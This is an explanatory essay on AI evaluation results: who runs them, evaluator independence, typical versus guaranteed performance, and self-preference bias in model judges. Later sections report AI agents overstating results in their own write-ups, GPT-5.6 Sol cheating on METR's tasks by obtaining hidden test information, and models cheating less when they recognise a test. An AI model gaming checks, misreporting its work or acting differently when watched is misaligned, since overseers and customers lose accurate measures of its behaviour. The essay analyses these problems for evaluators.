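# Who produced an AI evaluation result, and whether it describes or guarantees performance

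## What an evaluation result says and who produces it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and businesses and governments use them to decide what to adopt. Readers see most scores as a percentage with a word or two attached, and they can easily make two mistakes. They may trust a number that the tested system or its developer was able to influence, or they may take a description of how the system behaved as a guarantee that it will never do worse.

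Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' questions for online shops. The assistant answers 970 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the company writes "97% accurate" on its website. A shop owner who reads this does not know who ran the test, or who or what graded the answers. The owner also cannot tell whether the company is reporting a past result or promising the same accuracy in the future. If the assistant gets only 90% of next month's questions right, the owner cannot tell whether the company has broken a promise.

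The two problems are connected because any guaranteed minimum starts from a measurement. Suppose the company wants to turn its 97% into a guarantee of 95%. A statistician can compute a confidence bound from the 970 answers, which is a limit produced by a method that errs at a known rate, such as 5% of the time. But that rate accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. If the company dropped the forty hardest questions before the run, or the grader passed wrong answers that sounded helpful, the bound will be wrong, and a bigger test of the same kind will make it more precise without correcting the error. Even a flawless measurement of 97% by an outside laboratory would not be a guarantee, because nobody would have promised the shop anything.

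### From tasks to a published number

The company tested the model together with its tools, settings and safeguards, which make up the system under test. For the assistant, that system includes the language model, the instructions the company wrote for it, its access to order records, and any filter that checks a reply before the customer sees it. Changing the instructions creates a different system, which may score differently.

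Someone first has to choose the tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A company testing its own assistant can choose questions that the assistant handles well. It can also train the model on the test questions without meaning to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system trained on a benchmark's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen questions. That document is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. An outsider can prevent both problems by writing the questions and keeping them private. The US standards institute NIST has started a programme that tests models on such hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches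 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The harness is the software that gives the tasks to the system, lets it act and collects its answers, and it can change the score considerably. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public versions of one simple test, GPQA-Diamond, which consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each version uses a different prompt, and the default settings for randomness range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and randomness for a single model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so short a test. Scores for agents, which work through many steps with tools, are far more sensitive to the harness. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the part of the harness that supplies an agent's prompts and tools) changed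 the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Whoever writes the harness also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the system to show its full ability. The developer usually knows which prompts suit its model, and an outsider who does not may score the model too low. But an evaluator who tunes the harness to each model may end up fitting it to the test. The right amount of tuning depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a customer-facing product, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends prompts, interaction style and task difficulty close to real use. If the company ran its thousand questions with a special prompt that it does not ship, it tested a different system from the one shops can buy.

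The system then produces its answers, and this is the stage at which the tested model most directly influences the result. An agent with web access can sometimes find the test's answers online or exploit a fault in the test environment. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result. The firm that hosts the model can also affect the result. Epoch AI found hosts that returned errors or cut replies short, and one that ran a model at the same reasoning level whatever the evaluator requested. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's scores on tau-bench, a simulation of retail and airline customer service, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

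After that a judge, which may be a program, a person or a language model, decides whether each answer passes. Programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers in an unexpected form. People are the reference standard but are slow and expensive. Models can handle free text but need checking against people. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent can end a conversation by saying "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the conversation relies on the agent's own claim. A model judge may also show self-preference, scoring its own or its family's output higher than the output deserves. Judges can also fail good answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one airline task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The developer typically picks the judge for its own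 tests and writes the marking rules, but an outsider who gets the full transcripts can mark them again.

Adding up the marks also involves choices. The evaluator must decide how many times to try each question and what counts as success over several tries. An agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time will succeed on all of three tries only about 42% of the time. For customer-facing agents, whose users expect the same service every time, Anthropic recommends counting a task as a success only if every try succeeds. The evaluator must also decide what to do with runs that crash. Epoch AI scored crashes as failures when it compared hosts, but for its public results it normally repeats the run until there are no errors. OpenAI once reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 problems because it could not get the rest to run.

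Finally, someone publishes the results and chooses which ones appear and under what label. The developer of a large model does this in a system card, which reports the model's evaluations at release. The company with the support assistant put two words on a website and did not mention the thousand questions.

None of this is evidence that a particular developer has distorted a particular score. Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. But GPQA-Diamond is a short test with fixed answers, which makes its scores about the easiest to reproduce, and it would be a mistake to assume the same agreement for long agent tasks graded by a model.

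### Three parties and three kinds of independence

Product testing has long had terms for who did the test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking that things meet requirements, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first party provides the thing, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. The shop would be a second party if it tried the assistant on last year's customer emails before buying. A regulator that acts to protect consumers may also be a second party. If the provider hires a consultant and directs the work, the assessment is still first-party, because the category depends on who controls the assessment.

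In AI, the terms are used more loosely. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. An evaluation is called third-party if an organisation other than the developer or the customer runs it, even if that organisation has ties to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says third-party assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods of their own choosing, or add expertise and staff to the developer's internal assessment. ISO/IEC would class that last kind of work as first-party if the developer directs it.

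The label "third-party" therefore leaves open how free the evaluator was. Software engineers have a finer tool for this. When a failure could kill someone or lose a spacecraft, they bring in a separate team to check the software, and IEEE (2005), in an annex to its standard 1012 on verification and validation, defines that team's independence by three parameters:

- Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or test the shared ones for faults.
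- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that somebody other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can stop an awkward test by moving the money.

The standard has since gone through several revisions, and IEEE (2025) published the current one. NASA's software handbook names the same three parameters.

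An evaluator can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* gives an example from a committee's review of the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it was not financially independent because the programme paid for part of its checking work. IEEE describes teams that have their own management and budget but work side by side with the developers to get quick feedback, and it rates their technical independence as only conditional.

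The same gaps appear in AI. An outside laboratory may have its own managers and its own grant, but if it reruns a developer's tests with the developer's prompts and marking rules, it will repeat any flaw in the method. Another laboratory may write every question itself but depend on the developer for next year's income. An AI evaluation is independent when neither the developer nor the tested system can determine the result through method, management or money. For ordinary software, independence doesn't have to cover the system itself. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A rival company would be fully independent of the developer but a poor choice of evaluator, because it would have a stake in the outcome.

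Distance from the developers also has disadvantages. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA said that AI developers' own assessments had better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. It still judged these assessments unlikely to be sufficient, partly because those who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving.

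### Five statements behind one number

Even if the shop owner knew everything about who ran the test, "97% accurate" could still stand for at least five different statements.

| Kind of statement | What the company might mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a test | "The March version answered 970 of these 1,000 questions correctly." | A re-marking of the same answers |
| Estimate of the underlying rate | "It answers about 97% of questions like these correctly." | A fresh sample of similar questions |
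| Prediction about future use | "It will get about 97% of your customers' questions right next year." | Next year's results |
| Statement of intended behaviour | "We built it to answer accurately and to pass doubtful cases to staff." | Signs that the company aimed at something else |
| Commitment | "It will get at least 95% right each month, or we refund the fee." | A month below 95% with no refund |

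The record and the estimate are the hardest to tell apart because the figure is often the same in both. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's statistical guide for AI evaluators, calls the first benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) and the second generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Evaluators who report a single percentage often haven't decided which of the two it is. The estimate needs a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions might have been harder, and NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider one.

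A prediction also requires that future use resemble the test, which evaluators call external validity. The thousand questions may be tidy, one-line questions in English, while the shop's customers send three complaints in one message. ISO/IEC makes the same distinction between verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification can confirm that a claim about results already obtained is truthful, while validation can confirm only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

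A statement of intended behaviour differs from the others because a wrong answer does not refute it. The company can sincerely intend accuracy and fail to achieve it. A commitment differs from the other four because somebody owes something if it fails. Even a formal certificate does not create that obligation by itself. ISO/IEC notes that the assurance in a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

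### "Typical" and "minimum" on a datasheet

Electronics firms list typical and guaranteed performance in separate columns. An amplifier chip, for example, has an offset voltage, a small error that would ideally be zero. Texas Instruments' *OPA2990, OPA4990, OPA990* (2019) gives a typical offset of 300 microvolts for one family of amplifiers, and the firm expects about 68% of units to lie within that distance of zero. Nearly a third are therefore expected to be worse than "typical", and a buyer who gets one has no grounds for complaint. The maximum column gives 1,500 microvolts at 25°C. The firm's statistics imply that only about one unit in 1.7 million would exceed this maximum, but the guarantee rests on Texas Instruments' commitment to remove any such unit from production.

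The typical value is close to what AI evaluators can call a baseline, which is a measured description of how a named version behaved under stated conditions. (Evaluators also use "baseline" in a different sense, for a human score or an older model compared with the new one.) The guaranteed limit corresponds to a floor, a level that performance is guaranteed not to fall below under stated conditions, with someone answerable if it does. Because offset is an error, the floor on quality is given as a maximum offset, whereas a floor on a support assistant's accuracy would be given as a minimum.

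A calculated worst case lies between the two, and is easily mistaken for a floor. The same amplifiers have a typical figure for how far the offset drifts with temperature, but no maximum. An engineer can multiply the typical figure by six to get a value that only about one unit in 500 million should exceed. Texas Instruments shows how to do this, but warns that manufacturing can shift over time and that it cannot assure any figure outside the minimum and maximum columns. The word "minimum" does not always indicate a guarantee either. In some of its graphs, Microchip uses "Min." for the mean less three standard deviations, and it states in a note above them that it has neither tested nor guaranteed these values.

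A guaranteed floor can also cover conditions the maker didn't test. Analog Devices' *Typically Testing “Typical” in a Typical Manner* (2015) describes converters that the manufacturer tests only at room temperature and guarantees "by design" over the rest of their temperature range. The maker relies on its engineering for that range and accepts the blame if the engineering is wrong. In a reply to a reader of Texas Instruments' *Typical what does it mean in a data sheet specification*, an engineer at the firm wrote that testing and assuring limits "has real costs", and that chip makers commonly sell versions of a device with different tested limits at different prices.

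A chip maker can measure each unit before it leaves the factory and discard the bad ones, but the support company's model writes a new answer every time, and a customer may read a bad one before anyone has checked it. To guarantee a minimum level of performance, the company would have to block bad answers before customers see them, or promise a success rate over many answers and pay when the assistant misses it.

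## When a model grades or reports its own work

To block bad answers or promise a success rate, the company needs a way to decide which answers are bad. The assistant may write tens of thousands of answers a month, more than the staff can read, so the company will probably use a language model to grade them. If the grader comes from the same developer as the model inside the assistant, it isn't fully independent of what it grades, even if everyone at the company is honest.

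### How a language model acts as a judge

The harness sends the judge a prompt containing the customer's question, the assistant's answer and marking instructions, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer on a scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks the answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "tells the customer the refund deadline", and the harness adds up the results.

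A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right rather than biased, especially if it is a strong model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was correct. To identify bias, researchers therefore need a separate measure of answer quality, such as an answer key or the verdicts of other judges.

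Self-preference in a judge can give two equally accurate models different published scores. In an invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right. The judge, which comes from the first model's family, passes every right answer, but it also passes 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 10% of the second's. The first model gets credit for 800 + 60 = 860 answers and the second for 800 + 20 = 820, so their scores are 86% and 82%.

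In general, if a model is right on a share *a* of the questions and the judge passes a share *f* of its wrong answers, the score is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. The false lead shrinks as the models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to pass. If both models were right 95% of the time, the same judge would give them 96.5% and 95.5%. Both scores would still be too high, which matters when computing a guaranteed minimum from them.

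### Why a judge might favour its own family

One proposed cause is that the judge recognises its own text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output in a set. On coding tasks, when judges recognised their own failed work, they passed it 1.88 times as readily as unrelated models' failed work. When they didn't recognise it, they passed it only 0.72 times as readily. Judges can recognise their own answers without seeing a name. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine by having judges rank eight answers to each question. With the names hidden, judges ranked their own answer 1.24 places higher than other judges ranked it. Showing the names reduced the gap slightly, to 1.15 places.

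Another explanation for self-preference is familiarity. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that judges in effect treat probable text as good text. A model's own output is usually text it finds probable. If this were the full explanation, self-preference should disappear among outputs the judge finds about equally probable. Pombal and colleagues found that even among the quarter of outputs each judge found most probable, judges passed their own failed code 1.48 times as readily as other models'.

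The judge may also share the errors in the answer it grades. A model that has learned a wrong rule about refunds will write that rule in its own answers and accept it in those of a closely related model, even if it doesn't favour either model's text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges favoured their own incorrect answers particularly on questions where they performed badly.

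### How large the effect is

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own outputs even under strict yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. They measured how often a judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the judge in the invented example would have a ratio of 3.

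Twelve models served as both writers and judges. On instructions such as "use no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. The ratios were more extreme when the models judged whether code would pass a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of about 1.8, GPT-oss-120B about 6 and GPT-5 about 20, while two judges had ratios below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio describes how a small number of errors were distributed.

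GPT-5 writes good code, and its failures may be unusually hard to spot. To account for this, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 among the programs that were hardest to judge, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

No program can check most of the criteria for a good medical conversation. For these criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points higher than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that. But judges from the Llama family were less lenient towards their own failures than towards those of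 other models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found even more mixed results when they compared answers of equal quality. Two outside models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 everyday questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equal one, with the order reversed the second time. A choice counted only if the model made it both times.

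The researchers also measured how often each model consistently picked a given answer when neither answer was its own, and subtracted this baseline from the rate at which it picked its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of cases against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% of cases against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the two outside models judged whether answers were equal in quality. On deliberately difficult pairs, human experts agreed with those two models about 80% of the time.

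Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code in one study and disfavoured its own everyday answers in another. A developer who shows that a judge is fair on one task therefore cannot assume that it is fair on another.

The newest models show the effect too. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all the answers with the models' names removed. On average, every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. The mean gap was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors have not finished their own blind review, so it isn't yet known whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

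The choice of measure can reverse the apparent direction of the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, which alone would suggest a bias against its own work. But it ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones, and 2.2 places higher than the other judges did.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different developer if that model learned from the judge's output. Developers often train models on text written by another model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the resulting bias, in which the trained model, or "student", picks up the judge's preferences and the judge later rewards them.

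The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers, so the copies differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged contests between these students. Suppose one teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins in a contest and the other teacher gives that student 40%. The first teacher's figure is a fifth above the 50% average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two teachers, which would be 20% if both favored their own students equally.

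With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for students built on Mistral 7B and 27.9% for students built on Qwen 2.5 14B. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage is not universal. For the Mistral students, it also depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
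|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. The judges were about as accurate as guessing when asked to identify their students' writing. A small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. An outside evaluator who chooses a judge from a different company may still get a biased one, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

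### The narcissism objection

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference instead measured judges' difficulty with the questions. The studies they re-examined paired a judge's wrong or inferior answer with a better one from another model and counted how often the judge voted for its own. But a model that has answered a question wrongly often can't solve it, and may not be able to recognise the right answer either. If it guesses, it will choose the wrong answer about half the time, whether it or another model wrote that answer.

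The researchers therefore added a control that kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model. They measured self-preference as how much more the judge voted for its own wrong answer than for the replacement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote and other models' wrong answers to the same questions about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points.

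Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own. The remaining bias was largest in some of the bigger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias on MMLU was still 23 points.

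The objection is a good reason to distrust older figures that lack such a control. It does not account for the newer results, because most of the models in the experiment were at least a generation old. Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5, using medical criteria that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed according to the five-model vote. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer.

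The control also removes the effect of which questions the judge can solve, and that effect matters to a reader of the scores. Suppose the judge in the invented example does not favor its own text but cannot solve the questions that its own family gets wrong. It can solve the different questions that the rival gets wrong, so it catches more of the rival's mistakes. A control that compares wrong answers to the same question would find no self-preference, but the published scores would still be 86% and 82%.

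### Same-family judges in a system card

Developers use their own models as judges in some of their most important reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers, among other things, whether the model has dangerous tendencies. According to a LessWrong essay, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic used the model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, to summarise the new model's training transcripts so that reviewers could look for worrying behaviour, and to score how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. A variant of Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. The essay argues that agreement among such similar models may show only that they share the same assumptions.

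Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect the judge's biases. It tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and treated the result as evidence that self-preference was not a large factor. According to the essay, this test could detect only favouritism triggered by the label, not errors the two models share. The medical results support this criticism, since the judges there favoured their own answers just as much when the answers were unnamed. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.8, but on fewer scenarios. The essay does not show that any verdict in the card was wrong, and its author says the concerns do not show that the model is unsafe.

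### When the model writes the report

A model can also influence the record by describing its own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported giving two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it had the measured gains, but a reader with only the write-ups would have overestimated the methods.

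Models also tend to judge work they have just produced more leniently than the same work from another source. Even when a model finds the faults, it may play them down in its report. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

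The agents had raised many of the same problems in their own reviews but responded mainly by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that one agent mostly gave its own work a "weak reject" when the experts rejected it outright. The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient automated reviewer and cited it in their final reports. The human reviewers were not neutral either, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

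Developers sometimes turn such self-assessments into headline figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a Claude model helped rate Claude's contribution. A constant bias in the ratings could make the 26% too high but would not easily produce such a steep rise from below 1%, whereas a change in the rating model between February and August could produce one.

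METR, an outside non-profit that measures AI capabilities, investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This agrees with Anthropic's general picture, but it cannot confirm the 26% because METR estimated the speed of progress, not the share of work that Claude led. Anthropic also redacted part of the analysis before publication.

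### Which remedies work

Changing the judge's instructions has had modest and inconsistent effects. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that asking the judge to reason at length before its verdict appeared to reduce the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit varied by model and task once they applied their control, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues had more success when they made the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-preferring judges by an average of 31.5%.

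Using a judge from another model family removes the judge's most direct tie to the model it grades. In the invented example, a judge from an unrelated family might pass 10% of both models' wrong answers, so both would score 82%. The ranking would then be correct, but both scores would be two points too high. A judge from the rival's family could give the rival the false lead instead. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests using one model family only for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

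A panel of judges can outvote a biased member. Suppose the biased judge in the example joins two judges from unrelated families, and the majority decides. Each of the two added judges passes 10% of either model's wrong answers. If the three judges make their mistakes independently, the panel passes 6.4% of the first model's wrong answers and 2.8% of the rival's. The first model then scores 81.3% and the rival 80.6%, so the false lead falls from 4 points to 0.7.

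Real judges do not make mistakes independently. In the coding test, a panel of five large models from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20 to about 4, still far from 1. Pombal and colleagues also looked at criteria that every model had failed, where any agreement to pass an answer is a shared mistake, and found that the judges agreed more often than chance would predict. Across nearly 2,500 possible panels, the panels with more accurate members also had members with higher self-preference ratios on average, so choosing the most accurate judges does not by itself produce an unbiased panel.

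People can measure the remaining error by checking a sample of each model's passed answers separately. In the original example, 60 of the first model's 860 passed answers are wrong, as are 20 of the rival's 820. Checking 200 passed answers from each model should reveal about 14 mistakes for the first and 5 for the rival, enough to correct both scores to about 80%. At that sample size, the first model's corrected score is still uncertain by about three points either way. If the judge also fails some right answers, people need to check a sample of the failed answers too. Li and colleagues got their best result from a related method, using a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's output. This reduced a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

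When a program can check the outcome, that part of the test doesn't need a judge. Pombal and colleagues could measure self-preference on code only because they could run the code and see whether it passed. For the shop assistant, a program can check the order records to see whether a promised refund went through, and a model or a person can grade the tone of the message. The program also needs checking, because an agent can sometimes pass its check without doing the task.

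## When the tested model changes the outcome of the test

An agent can get credit for a task by cheating its way past the program that checks its work. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. The model cheated so often that METR got three very different results from the same runs, depending on how it scored the cheating.

### Three results from the same runs

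METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. It has a suite of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. Models usually succeed on tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

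The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the ratio of t to h, a few extra successes on the longest tasks can multiply the horizon instead of adding an hour or two.

METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows as cheating. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

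| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a suite has ten tasks that would each take a person about 16 hours. The model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the horizon below 16 hours, at about 16 hours and above 16 hours, respectively.

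Each rule has a reasonable case. Counting cheating as failure matches what a customer would experience, since code that only passes the tests is no use to someone who needs it to work. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability, which is more worrying than overstating it if the evaluator is looking for dangerous capabilities. The rule also depends on detecting the cheating, because any that METR missed still counted as success.

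An evaluator that leaves out the cheating attempts doesn't have to guess what an honest attempt would have achieved. This would be fair if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

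Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software skill, because the time a person needs to solve a task honestly is a poor guide to how hard it is to get around the check. It is more useful as an upper limit, since it assumes that the model could have solved every task on which it cheated, while counting cheating as failure assumes that it could have solved none. If METR caught all the cheating, the model's true figure should lie between the two, but a range from 11 hours to more than 270 is too wide to be much help.

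METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the 71-hour figure rests on too little data. The interval of 5 to 40 hours around the 11.3-hour estimate accounts only for chance, not for the choice of scoring rule, so the estimate looks more precise than it is. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another honest laboratory might have got a different number from the same model.

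METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures.

The problem has persisted since June. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some newer models do seem to cheat less. The security startup Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives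 much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

A low rate of cheating in a test may itself be a response to the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

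### Evaluation awareness and what it does to a score

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test won't correct the result. Suppose the shop assistant recognises 60% of the company's test questions as tests, takes more care with them and gets 99% right. When it believes it is talking to a real customer, it gets 94% right. The test result is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 94% = 97%, but its accuracy with customers is 94%. Increasing the test from 1,000 questions to 100,000 shrinks the usual margin of error from about 1.1 points either way to about 0.1, which makes the company more confident in a figure that is still three points too high. If the company has guaranteed 95% based on that figure, it can expect to fall short.

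This error equals the share of test questions that the model recognises as tests, multiplied by the difference that recognition makes to its success rate. This assumes that the model never mistakes a real customer for a test. An evaluator needs both numbers to correct the score. Recent system cards give much more information about how often models recognise tests than about how much recognition changes their behaviour.

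Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

To get these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. The method can detect awareness that the model never puts into words, but it depends on a judge, which may be biased.

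Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing also on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and studies of the model's internals.

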